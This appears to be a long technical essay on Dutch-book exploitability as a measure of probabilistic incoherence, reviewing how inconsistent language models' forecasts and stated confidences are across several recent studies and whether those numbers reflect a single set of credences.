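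If the total stake is limited to 1, the opponent sells the first believer a bet that pays 0.50 on each kind of weather. He collects 0.60 in total and pays out 0.50, for a profit of 0.10. He sells the racegoer a bet that pays 0.10 on each horse, collects 0.13 in total and pays out 0.10, for a profit of 0.03. By this measure, the weather credences are more than three times as exploitable as the race credences. If he may instead stake up to 1 on *each* bet, he makes 0.20 on the weather and 0.30 on the race, so the race credences are more exploitable.

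| Limit on the bets | Rain and no rain, 0.6 each | Ten horses, 0.13 each |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes total 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Each stake is at most 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Squared stakes total 1 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| The believer puts up 1 in total | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| The opponent puts up 1 in total | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The first three limits each correspond to a distance from the nearest coherent credences. A cap on the total stake gives the largest adjustment to any single credence, as above. A cap on each stake gives the sum of all the adjustments. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, states a weighted version of this, which he credits to De Bona and Finger, and contrasts it with Andrews and Sarkar's choice. A cap on the squared stakes gives straight-line distance, which de Finetti used in his geometrical proof. The square of this distance is the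 amount by which a forecaster could be sure to lower her total squared error, which is closely tied to the Brier score, by moving to the nearest coherent credences.

The last two rows follow Schervish and colleagues, who call the sure loss divided by the believer's stake the rate of loss, and the sure loss divided by her opponent's stake the rate of profit. If she buys a bet on rain for 0.60, for example, she stakes 0.60 and he stakes the other 0.40 of the payout. Bets on long shots require very little of her money and a lot of his, so the race looks bad by the rate of loss and almost harmless by the rate of profit.

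The choice even affects which bets make up the best book. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, consider credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 in three outcomes of which exactly one will happen. If the opponent sells equal bets on all three, he is guaranteed 0.50 and has to put up 1.50, a rate of profit of 1/3. If he leaves out the third outcome, he is guaranteed 0.30 and has to put up 0.70, a rate of 3/7. As a fraction of the total stake, though, his guaranteed profit is higher with all three bets (0.17) than with two (0.15).

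None of these is the true measure of incoherence. Someone who reads a model's answers one at a time will care most about how far at least one answer must be from any coherent set of answers, and capping the total stakes measures this. A company that buys one unit of cover against each of ten mutually exclusive risks, at 0.13 apiece, loses 0.30, so capping each bet gives it the better measure.

Capping total stakes also means that the measure can miss additional mistakes. Suppose the believer with 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has the same pair of credences about whether the home side will win tomorrow's match. Her exploitability is still 0.10, because the opponent gains nothing by splitting his one unit between two equally good books. A smaller mistake elsewhere wouldn't change the figure either. The sum of the adjustments counts the second mistake, rising from 0.20 to 0.40, but it can also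 grow large merely because a tester asked hundreds of questions and each answer was slightly off.

### Scores depend on the questions

Andrews and Sarkar note that exploitability can never fall when a tester adds a question, since the opponent can ignore the new answer and place the same bets as before. But it can rise, and adding the third football credence raises it from 0 to 0.17. A model that scores 0 on two questions may therefore be no more coherent than one that scores 0.17 on three.

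The score also depends on how many claims the tester lets the opponent bet on at once. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* defines a series of scores in which the limit is two claims, then three, and so on. An opponent limited to two claims cannot exploit the football credences, even if he can see all three.

The scores also don't share a common scale. The exploitability of credences in a claim and its negation is at most 0.5, a value it reaches when both credences are 1 or both are 0. For the ten-horse race, it can reach 0.9, if someone is certain of each horse that it will win.

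Averaging doesn't solve the problem. Kato gives each question a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, so his distance is an average adjustment instead of a sum. With equal weights, the rain credences score 0.10. Adding eight unrelated questions with coherent answers lowers the score to 0.02, though the believer is as confused about the weather as before. Scores for separate parts of a question set can't be added up either. An answer of 0.8 to a question shows no incoherence by itself, and neither does an answer of 0.8 to its negation, but Kato's score for the two together is 0.3.

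It would help if a tester could at least drop answers unrelated to the conflict. Researchers who study inconsistent databases call this requirement independence: removing a statement that belongs to no smallest conflicting group should leave the score unchanged. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) scores a set of probabilities by the smallest change that would make them consistent. The properties it lists for this measure include independence, continuity (small changes in the probabilities change the score only slightly) and consistency (only consistent sets score zero). De Bona and Finger found that no measure can have all three.

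For example, someone might have credence 0.3 in rain, 0.2 in rain without wind, and slightly more than 0.3 in rain with wind. Rain can't be less likely than rain with wind, so those two credences conflict slightly. The credence in rain without wind is compatible with each of them on its own, so under independence we can ignore it, which leaves a score close to zero. If the credence in rain with wind drops to exactly 0.3, the conflict between the pair disappears. But the three credences still don't fit together, because the credences in rain with and without wind add up to 0.5, not 0.3. Their exploitability is 0.07. A measure that satisfied independence would have to jump at this point from almost zero to some definite positive amount.

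The distance measures avoid the jump by violating independence, so a claim that looks irrelevant to a conflict can still raise the score. Comparing models is safe only if they answered the same questions and the tester limited the bets in the same way.

### Is the bookmaker still needed?

If exploitability is just a distance, a tester could calculate it without mentioning bets. But bets might still be useful for showing how much harm the incoherence does. Julia Staffel uses them partly in this way in her book *Unsettled Thoughts*. She argues that it is better to be less incoherent even if perfect coherence is out of reach, because a believer who moves straight towards the nearest coherent credences becomes steadily less exploitable and is sure to become more accurate.

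Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, agrees about the accuracy but denies that exploitability measures practical harm. In his example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. He has credence 0.2 in heads but also 0.2 in tails, which is incoherent. An opponent can buy a bet on heads and a bet on tails from him for 0.40 in total and collect 1 however the coin lands, so his exploitability is 0.30. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5.

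Suppose Joshua has a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. He can choose between a safe option, which pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and a gamble, which loses him 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. If he relies on his credence in heads, he correctly values the gamble at 4.6 and the safe option at 3.8. If he raises that credence to 0.5, he will value the gamble at only 2.5 and the safe option at 3.5, and will choose wrongly. Relying on his credence in tails would already have led him to choose wrongly, and raising it to 0.5 doesn't fix that. He should leave his credence in heads alone and raise his credence in tails to 0.8. The result is also coherent, but it requires moving one credence by 0.6, twice as far as either would move to reach 0.5 and 0.5.

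Konek's case depends on Joshua knowing the chances. Someone who knew nothing about the coin would have no better credences to adopt than 0.5 and 0.5. But people usually know something about the questions they ask a model, and the model might too. The distance measures how much the answers must change to become coherent, but it gives no reason to think the smallest change is the right one.

The distance can also be large when each answer is well calibrated. In one of Kato's examples, adapted here to the weather, it rains on half of all days. A model answers "will it rain?" with 0 or 1 and is always correct, but it answers "will it stay dry?" with 0.5 every day. Both series are perfectly calibrated, yet the two answers are 0.25 away from coherence every day.

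So the size of the guaranteed profit is a poor guide to how much harm a model's answers will do. The bets themselves are more useful. Solving the linear program gives the tester a list of stakes as well as a score. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock example, the model had answered fourteen questions, and the stakes were zero on all but three. The score alone shows only that something was off by 0.01113. From the stakes, the tester can identify three answers that can't all be right, but not which of them to change.

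## How exploitable are language models' forecasts?

Some inconsistencies in language models' forecasts can be spotted without calculation. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to predict sporting records for a series of future years, and some of the predicted records got worse over time. They wanted a way to find errors in forecasts that nobody can check yet, either because the events are years away or because the model forecasts better than the people judging it.

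The study tested GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 on 380 questions, in 1,220 variants, using four checks. The answers to a question and to its negation should add up to 1. The answers to two wordings of the same question should match. Forecasts of a quantity that can only rise, or only fall, shouldn't change direction. The chance of *A* given *B*, times the chance of *B*, should equal the chance of *B* given *A*, times the chance of *A*, because both products are the chance that *A* and *B* both happen. The study scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted it as strong if it scored above 0.2.

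| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change of direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on everything except conditional probabilities. The last row looks worse than it is, though, because smaller errors count as strong violations there. A negation pair is a strong violation only if its two answers add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. For conditional probabilities, the score is the square root of the gap between the two products, so any gap above 0.04 counts.

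*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) scores ten kinds of check on one scale. A trader deals with a simulated market maker whose opening prices are the model's answers. If the trader moves the price of a claim from *p* to *q*, he earns log(*q*/*p*) if the claim turns out true and log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it turns out false. The score is the largest total profit he can guarantee. An error of a given size scores higher near 0 or 1. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 to a claim and its negation score 0.01, while answers of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.06, although both sums differ from 1 by 0.1. Measured per unit of total stake, exploitability is 0.05 for both pairs.

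Paleka and colleagues set the threshold for passing a check at 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, failed 58 per cent of the negation pairs built from questions on forecasting websites. It failed 24 per cent of the checks that compare its forecast for "*A* and *B*" with its separate forecasts for *A* and *B*.

Neither group found a fix for one consistency check that carried over to the rest. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, strong negation violations fell to 2.9 per cent, but strong rewording violations rose to 17.3 per cent. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to fit one kind of check, which improved results on that kind but not reliably on others.

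### Fourteen questions about a stock

A model can pass every check a tester thinks of and still be open to a Dutch book that combines several answers, as with the three football credences. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this problem by fixing a small set of questions and using a linear program to search every combination of bets on the answers.

The test covered 100 stock-days, with two stocks for each of 50 trading days between August and December 2025. For each stock-day, the model used the last 60 daily returns to forecast the next one. The possible returns were divided into four ranges, measured in standard deviations: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. Excluding the impossible event and the certain one, these ranges combine into 14 events, such as "not below −1". Each event had its own session.

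Of the 15 models tested, the most coherent was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. An opponent could guarantee an average profit against it of 0.002067 per unit of total stake, or about 2 for every 1,000 staked. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.1994. For comparison, someone who answered 0.5 to all 14 questions would score 0.25, because they would pay 2 for four bets, one on each range, and get back 1, a loss of 0.25 per bet.

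The other 13 models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell in between. Several newer and stronger models therefore gave less coherent answers than an older one. Andrews and Sarkar had chosen GPT-OSS-120B as their main model partly because it looked unusually coherent in early trials on other data. They also ran every model at its provider's default reasoning settings, and they haven't shown that the ranking would hold if they asked the questions differently.

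GPT-OSS-120B's average was low, but its errors were larger on some stock-days. The guaranteed profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15 and at least 0.01 on six. Since exploitability is also a distance, the worst of the 14 answers on each of those six stock-days was off by a percentage point or more on average, whatever the right probabilities were.

The models' accuracy varied much less than their coherence, with Brier scores ranging only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. The coherence and accuracy rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.9143, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The 15 models form 105 possible pairs. At the 95 per cent level, Andrews and Sarkar could tell the two models apart by exploitability in 101 pairs, but by Brier score in only 32.

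The Brier scores fall in a narrow range partly because nobody can predict a stock's next-day return very well. If returns followed a bell curve centred on zero, a forecaster who knew only how often they land in each range would expect a Brier score of about 0.205. Most of each model's score therefore comes from the unpredictability of the market, which doesn't affect exploitability. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training, which would improve their accuracy.

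### Changing the question

Andrews and Sarkar ran all their variations only on GPT-OSS-120B. In one, the model saw two stocks at once and answered 14 questions about each, plus 16 about both together, such as whether the first would land in its lowest range and the second in its highest. Adding these 16 questions raised the guaranteed profit by 0.00244, which is more than the average guaranteed profit in the basic experiment. Questions that linked the returns on several days also raised it.

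Some increase was likely, because adding questions can never lower exploitability. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of eight questions each. In half of the sets for two stocks, four joint questions covered all the ways one stock could land in a particular range, so their answers should have added up to the answer for that range. In the other half, the joint questions were spread over different ranges, so no such sum applied. The sets with the extra sum were more exploitable by 0.00097, and a similar comparison for two days gave a difference of 0.0021. The individual answers in those sets weren't necessarily any worse, because an extra equation can expose errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

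The next set of variations kept the 14 next-day events and changed how the model met them.

| Change | Effect on the guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| State how many of the 60 returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count them itself, then use its judgement | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its negation together | Lower |
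| Ask about two less closely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Higher for most remarks |

The first two changes direct the model to the same numbers but have opposite results. If the model had to do the counting, it may have miscounted or adjusted the counts by different amounts in different sessions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A good forecaster should use the information in a headline, but a model that reads it afresh in 14 sessions can weight it differently each time.

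In the irrelevant remarks, the person asking for the forecast mentioned, for example, having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70 per cent. The two most damaging remarks were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a statement that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70 per cent. Remarks like these could raise the guaranteed profit about tenfold.

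A small shift in the answers is enough to make them much more exploitable. Every question came with the same gut feeling of 70 per cent, whether it was about an event or its negation. Suppose the answers start out coherent and each moves a twentieth of the way towards 0.70. The answers for the four ranges then add up to 1.09, and an opponent can guarantee more than 0.02 per unit staked, ten times GPT-OSS-120B's average in the basic experiment.

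Asking about all 14 events at once reduced exploitability to roughly what rounding could produce, so the model can answer these questions coherently when it sees them together. But few users would ask 14 questions to get one answer. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that rewarding a model during training for the coherence of a whole set of answers might also help when it is asked a single question.

They also asked for forecasts of one-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, whose accuracy nobody can measure yet. GPT-OSS-120B's exploitability was 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, three to four times as high as for next-day returns.

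### Rounding and randomness

GPT-OSS-120B's average guaranteed profit on the next-day questions is about 40 times the 0.00005 that rounding could explain.

Rounding may matter more in tests like Filbry and colleagues', which count every violation, however small. A model that rounds to the nearest 5 per cent moves each answer by up to 0.025. Shifts of that size are just large enough to produce the Dutch book against Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers about the 2028 US election, but not the one against its answers about Taiwan.

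Randomness also explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. The model gave the same answer in all five runs to 95 per cent of the questions, so there was little variation to average out. In earlier work on older models, Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times and concluded that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

Variation between runs seems to matter more when a model looks things up. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with a web search. Averaging ten runs reduced its violations by 42 per cent on sets of claims where exactly one must be true, though more than half of the inconsistency remained. A search can turn up different articles on each run, whereas GPT-OSS-120B was given the same 60 returns every time.

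### Questions about the world

Stock returns are convenient because the logical relations between the ranges are exact, but Andrews and Sarkar's results don't show how coherent models are on other subjects. Yuan and colleagues used ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions from prediction markets and public datasets. For each question, they had another model write a negation, a set of alternatives, and stricter and looser versions.

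The GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers to a question and its negation often did not add up to 1. The squared error averaged 0.047, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.22 and an exploitability of about 0.11 for the pair. That exploitability is roughly 50 times GPT-OSS-120B's average on the stock questions, even though a tester who checks only negation pairs has far fewer bets to choose from.

Yuan and colleagues then trained a small model to read the forecasts for a group of related questions, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise each forecast. The revisions removed 82 to 90 per cent of the inconsistency, depending on the check, and lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the written reasoning, the Brier score improved less than a third as much.

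Filbry and colleagues also took their questions from ForecastBench, and tested three models on 30 groups of related questions, ten for each of three kinds of check. When they asked each question in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and check had more than half of its groups allow a Dutch book. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60 per cent chance that Russia would control at least 70 per cent of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80 per cent chance that it would control at least 75 per cent. When they asked the questions one after another in a single chat, the share of groups that allowed a Dutch book fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model.

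A few of these violations may not be real. In one pair of questions, the first is whether courts will "block" a set of restrictions on postal voting, and the second is whether they will "strike down" the same restrictions. Filbry and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Qwen 2.5 32B, the third model, gave 70 per cent to the first and 60 per cent to the second, which is coherent on that reading. The problem doesn't affect the Donbass answers or the stock questions.

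Training a model to forecast well seems to make it somewhat more coherent as a side effect. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a small model's results on Paleka and colleagues' checks before and after such training. The guaranteed profit fell by 15 per cent overall and by 75 per cent on the checks for "*A* and *B*", but the results on the negation checks got worse.

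### What the incoherence costs

All these tests treat a model's answers as prices, although nobody trades at them. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) used questions with known outcomes to estimate how much a bettor who relied on such answers would lose. The experiment imitated systems that split a problem between several models. In one example, four specialists each estimated the chance that the largest IPO by an American AI start-up in 2026 would come from a given sector. Each specialist saw only one of the four sectors, and their answers added up to 2.50. An opponent could have guaranteed a profit of about 0.37 per unit staked.

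In the main experiment, Kotawala first made each model's own answers to a group of questions coherent, then built a combined forecast by taking each answer from a model chosen at random. Any incoherence in the combined forecast therefore came from mixing. For groups in which exactly one of the listed outcomes could happen, 94 per cent of the combined forecasts from four cheaper models were incoherent. The share was 97.8 per cent for a stronger panel of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, but the average straight-line distance from coherence was smaller, at 0.072 compared with 0.118 for the cheaper panel. Mixing four runs of a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, still gave an average distance of 0.058, so differences between models can't be the only cause.

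Kotawala then supposed that a bettor divides her money among the outcomes in proportion to the combined forecast. If she first replaces the forecast with the nearest coherent one, the share of her money on the outcome that happens rises by about 12 per cent on a typical bet. That figure is for the cheaper models. For the stronger panel, which Kotawala tested on fewer bets, the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The gain also depends on the betting rule. Some rules make the forecast coherent when setting the stakes, and bettors who used one of these gained less than 1 per cent from correcting the forecast first.

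## Do a model's answers express a single set of credences?

In two separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60 per cent probability to Russia holding at least 70 per cent of the Donbass and an 80 per cent probability to it holding at least 75 per cent. These answers can't both be right, but they show that Gemini's beliefs are incoherent only if its answers express its beliefs and the two chats count as a single believer. If two people had each given one of these answers, nobody would call either of them incoherent.

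*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) argues that a failed test shows only that the model's beliefs are incoherent, or that the procedure for eliciting them is unfaithful, or both. The paper takes for granted that the answers come from a single believer. If someone is asked in one conversation whether it will rain, and in another whether it will rain and be cold, her answers are still subject to the rules of probability, because she takes her beliefs with her from one conversation to the next. But a language model starts each conversation with only its training and whatever is in the context.

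The assumption about reporting is no more certain. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think it plausible that models have credences, but warn that most claims about those credences could still be false because the experimental techniques may not track them.

### Three ways to get a number

Matta and colleagues compare three techniques. In the simplest, the model answers a question and the tester then asks for the probability that its answer is correct. In the second, the tester shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". If these are 0.45 and 0.05, the model's confidence in the answer is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 0.9. In the third, the tester puts the same question to the model 16 times, groups the answers by meaning, and uses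 the share that agree as the confidence. If 12 of the 16 answers are "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 0.75.

A model's stated probability is a good guide to its credence only if the model can tell how sure it is and express that as a number. Using agreement among samples instead assumes that the model gives each answer with a frequency that matches its credence in it. There is little reason to expect this, since a person who is 70 per cent sure that the answer is Paris will say "Paris" every time.

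The share also depends on temperature, a software setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model's next token is "Paris" with probability 0.7 and "Lyon" with probability 0.3. At 0.5, the setting that Matta and colleagues used, the software squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The model then answers "Paris" 84 per cent of the time instead of 70 per cent, but its credence in that answer can't be both 0.84 and 0.7.

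If all these techniques measured the same thing, they would at least agree on which answers a model is surer of. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) compared ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For only 592 of the questions, the answer the model was most likely to generate was also the one it was most likely to endorse when asked.

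Different ways of asking a model for its confidence can also produce inconsistent answers. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and for a choice between answering and passing. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0. The rank correlations between these formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25.

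The correlations are low partly because the stated confidence numbers hardly varied, with 13,121 of 15,000 at 90 or higher. But the models also passed on 27 per cent of the questions where their stated confidence was at least 90 per cent. Someone with credence *p* in her answer expects *p* − 2(1 − *p*) points from giving it, which is positive whenever *p* is above 2/3 and equals 0.7 when *p* is 0.9. So either the stated 90s weren't the models' credences, or their choices to answer or pass weren't aimed at scoring points.

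Token probabilities depend on the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and measured the probability of its tokens in different contexts, using five open models and four sets of questions. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that originally produced the answer. Part of the gap presumably comes from wording, since a chat model may reply to a bare question with a full sentence, while a request for a short guess makes any short answer more likely. But the context also changed the order of the answers. A right answer outranked a wrong one 57 per cent of the time after the bare question and 76 per cent of the time after the original prompt, so rescaling cannot turn one set of scores into the other.

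A model's stated confidence in an answer even depends on who appears to have given it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) places the same multiple-choice answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn, then asks how confident the model is. Kim and Kang cite the finding that chat models are more confident when the answer appears to be their own. Some of this inconsistency is smaller in larger models, whose stated confidence varied less in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) when the tester reworded the request for it.

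### Do models act on the numbers they state?

A model's stated probability is more likely to reflect its credence if the model's decisions fit that probability. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of an illness. In a separate context, they asked the same model to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5 on four medical tasks.

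If a model's stated probability sums up everything it has gathered from a patient's records, then among patients given a 30 per cent chance of illness, those it goes on to diagnose as ill should be ill no more often than the rest. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions carried some extra information about who was ill, though usually not much. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting illness by 5 or 6 per cent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. Rounding could account for some of this, because a model that rounds both 0.47 and 0.53 to 0.5 might still diagnose illness only in the patient at 0.53.

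The stated probabilities of the stronger models therefore come fairly close to what guides their decisions, but they still break the probability axioms. Yamin and colleagues checked whether each probability of illness equalled the weighted average of the probabilities the model gave after learning one more fact about the patient. The models' errors were usually much larger than those of a simple statistical predictor, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

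### Rival answers that are all nearly certain

Matta and colleagues ran their main experiments on a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. They asked it 1,500 short factual questions 16 times each and, for each question, added up its confidence in the different answers it gave. They also measured calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and the share of answers that were right.

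| | Stated number | Token "True" | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the total and 1 | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| How often a right answer outranks a wrong one | 56% | 60% | 83% |

The zero in the first row is not evidence of coherence, because shares of the same set of samples always add up to 1. The other two gaps are very large. A model that is certain of each of six rival answers has an exploitability of at least 0.83, by the same calculation as for the ten-horse race.

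The measure treats a total below 1 as an error, but a model may suspect that all the answers it gave are wrong. Llama 3.2 3B had a gap of exactly 1 and a calibration error of zero, which is what we would see if it gave every answer a confidence of 0 and got every question wrong. Those confidences would be coherent and accurate. This flaw in the measure matters little here, because a total below 1 can produce a gap of at most 1, so an average gap of 5 has to come from totals far above 1.

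One could still object that these numbers don't belong to one believer, because the model stated each of them in a separate conversation, just after reasoning its way to that answer. Six people who had each worked out a different answer might all be nearly certain, and each could be coherent. But they would be badly overconfident, because at most one of them could be right. If we treat each conversation as a separate believer, the model's credences are inaccurate instead of incoherent, which is no better for anyone who relies on them.

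Wang and Stengel-Eskin raise a similar possibility. A model that has never heard of Kang Ji-hwan might give 60 per cent to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60 per cent to the claim that he was born in 1990. They suggest this "may not be strictly irrational", because each number reflects the fact that someone has put that claim forward. But they also found that correcting for this effect helps. They divided the confidence in an answer by the total confidence in its rivals whenever that total exceeded 1, and averaged the result with agreement among samples. On two sets of trivia questions, this reduced the calibration error by an average of 0.077 and 0.092 compared with the best alternative method. The sampling step may account for part of the gain, but merely mentioning a claim seems to raise a model's confidence in it more than it should.

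Confidences close to 1 can also make a model look more coherent than it is. Many consistency checks compare one confidence with another, or with the product of two others, and a model that answers 1 to everything passes all of these. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* reports a similar problem in Qwen2.5-7B. The model's exploitability within any one question format was close to zero, but most of its answers were close to 0 or 1, even those about invented people and objects.

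### When learning the truth lowers confidence

Matta and colleagues tested a model on questions that take two steps, such as "Where was the director of this film born?" They compared its confidence in its answer to the whole question with its confidence in the second step once it had the right answer to the first. The second step alone should be easier, so they counted a violation whenever the model was less confident in it than in the whole question. They found violations on 4.9 per cent of questions when they measured confidence with scores that bunched near 1, and on 31.0 per cent when they measured it by agreement among samples. They concluded that the near-certain scores had masked genuine incoherence.

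Many of those drops may be coherent. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 that Alice directed the film and is certain that Alice was born in Leeds. Its credence that the director was born in Leeds is then at least 0.95. In fact Beth directed the film, so the second step becomes "Where was Beth born?" The model has little information about Beth and gives its best guess, Hull, a credence of 0.3. The test records a violation of at least 0.65, but these credences are coherent, because the first answer was based on Alice and the second is about Beth.

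According to Matta and colleagues, in any world where the model's answer to the whole question is right, its answer to the second step is also right, "by construction of the dataset". The dataset establishes that Beth directed the film, but the model doesn't know that. In the worlds it considers likely, Alice directed the film, and "Leeds" is the right answer to the whole question wherever Beth was born.

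The check can be repaired using *q*, the model's credence in the right first step, here that Beth directed the film. The answer to the whole question can be right only if either Beth directed the film and was born in the place named, which can't be more likely than the model's best answer to the second step, or somebody else directed it, which has probability 1 − *q*. A coherent model's confidence can therefore drop by as much as 1 − *q* from the whole question to the second step, and only a larger drop breaks the axioms. If *q* is 0.05, a drop of 0.9 is allowed. Matta and colleagues measured *q* for a different check, so they could apply this correction, but their figure of 31 per cent includes every drop, however small.

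That other check has the same problem. It compares confidence in the whole answer with the product of *q* and the confidence in the second step. In the film example, it would compare at least 0.95 with 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 and report a huge error where there is none. An appendix instead describes each pair as the whole question and its *first* step, but this doesn't help, because a model can be rightly more confident in the whole answer than in the first step. If it is unsure whether Alice or Carol directed the film, but confident that both were born in Leeds, it should be more confident of the birthplace than of the director.

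Chance also produces false alarms. If a model gives its favourite answer 80 per cent of the time to both questions, there is no real drop, but in 16 samples of each, the share for the whole question will still be higher about 41 per cent of the time. Matta and colleagues argue that noise didn't cause the violations they found, because taking more samples increased them, but their evidence comes from a test of rewording. They also ran the entailment check on five other models and found rates from 14 to 40 per cent, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points, which implies that each rate is based on roughly 14 to 40 questions.

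So the 31 per cent is an upper limit on the real violations that this check detected, and the true share could be much lower. Even the real violations might not come from the model's beliefs. By Matta and colleagues' own rule, a tester may attribute violations to the beliefs only if the elicitation method gives the same result when the wording changes, but agreement among samples changed by 0.163 on average between two wordings of the same question.

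### Separate chats and single chats

Filbry and colleagues used logical relations that hold whatever a model believes. For example, anyone who controls 75 per cent of a region also controls at least 70 per cent of it. Ten of their 30 scenarios paired a question with its negation, ten paired a question with a rewording, and ten asked the same question with six increasingly demanding thresholds. For the two stronger models, Dutch books were common when the questions were asked in separate chats but rare when they were asked in the same chat.

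Because the test counts violations of any size, it can count randomness as incoherence. Suppose a model answers a question with either 0.30 or 0.35, with equal probability, regardless of the wording. Two wordings in separate chats will then get different answers half the time, and each difference will count as a violation. A series of six thresholds contains 15 pairs, and a single pair in the wrong order makes the series fail. Filbry and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, so some randomness was likely, and asking the identical question in two chats would have been a useful control. But randomness is unlikely to explain the larger violations, especially where models made the same mistake. Gemini and Gemma each rated Nvidia's share price as 10 percentage points *more* likely to close below $140 in 2026 than to close below $150.

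Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting representation that all their conversations share. They then treat answers within a conversation as coherent enough for their experiments on updating. The results are consistent with this, but they don't show that a conversation has a settled set of credences from the start. In the single chats, the model could see its earlier answers, so after saying 0.6 for rain it could get 0.4 for no rain by subtraction. If the tester had asked about no rain first, the model might have said 0.6 for that and then 0.4 for rain. Each chat would be coherent, but the two would give different probabilities for rain. Asking the questions in both orders would show how often the order changes the answers.

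### Two authors, two prices

A theorem in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* explains how a perfect predictor of text comes to give the same claim two different probabilities. Suppose two authors have each written half of a body of text. One always writes that a certain painting is genuine, and the other always writes that it is a forgery. The first author writes 60 per cent of her texts in a formal style and the rest in a casual one, while the second writes 40 per cent formally and the rest casually.

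If a text is formal, there is a 60 per cent chance that the first author wrote it. A perfect predictor therefore gives "genuine" a probability of 0.6 when the text so far is formal and 0.4 when it is casual. An opponent can buy a bet on "genuine" at 0.4 and sell it at 0.6, for a profit of 0.20.

In the general version, a share (1 + *r*)/2 of the first author's texts and (1 − *r*)/2 of the second author's are formal. By Bayes' rule, the perfect predictor gives "genuine" a probability of (1 + *r*)/2 after formal text and (1 − *r*)/2 after casual text. Betting on "genuine" at the lower probability and against it at the higher one guarantees a profit of *r*, or *r*/2 per unit of total stake. More data and a larger model can't remove this profit, because they only bring the model closer to these probabilities. Training on text prediction scores how well the model continues each passage, but never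 compares the probabilities it gives the same claim in two passages.

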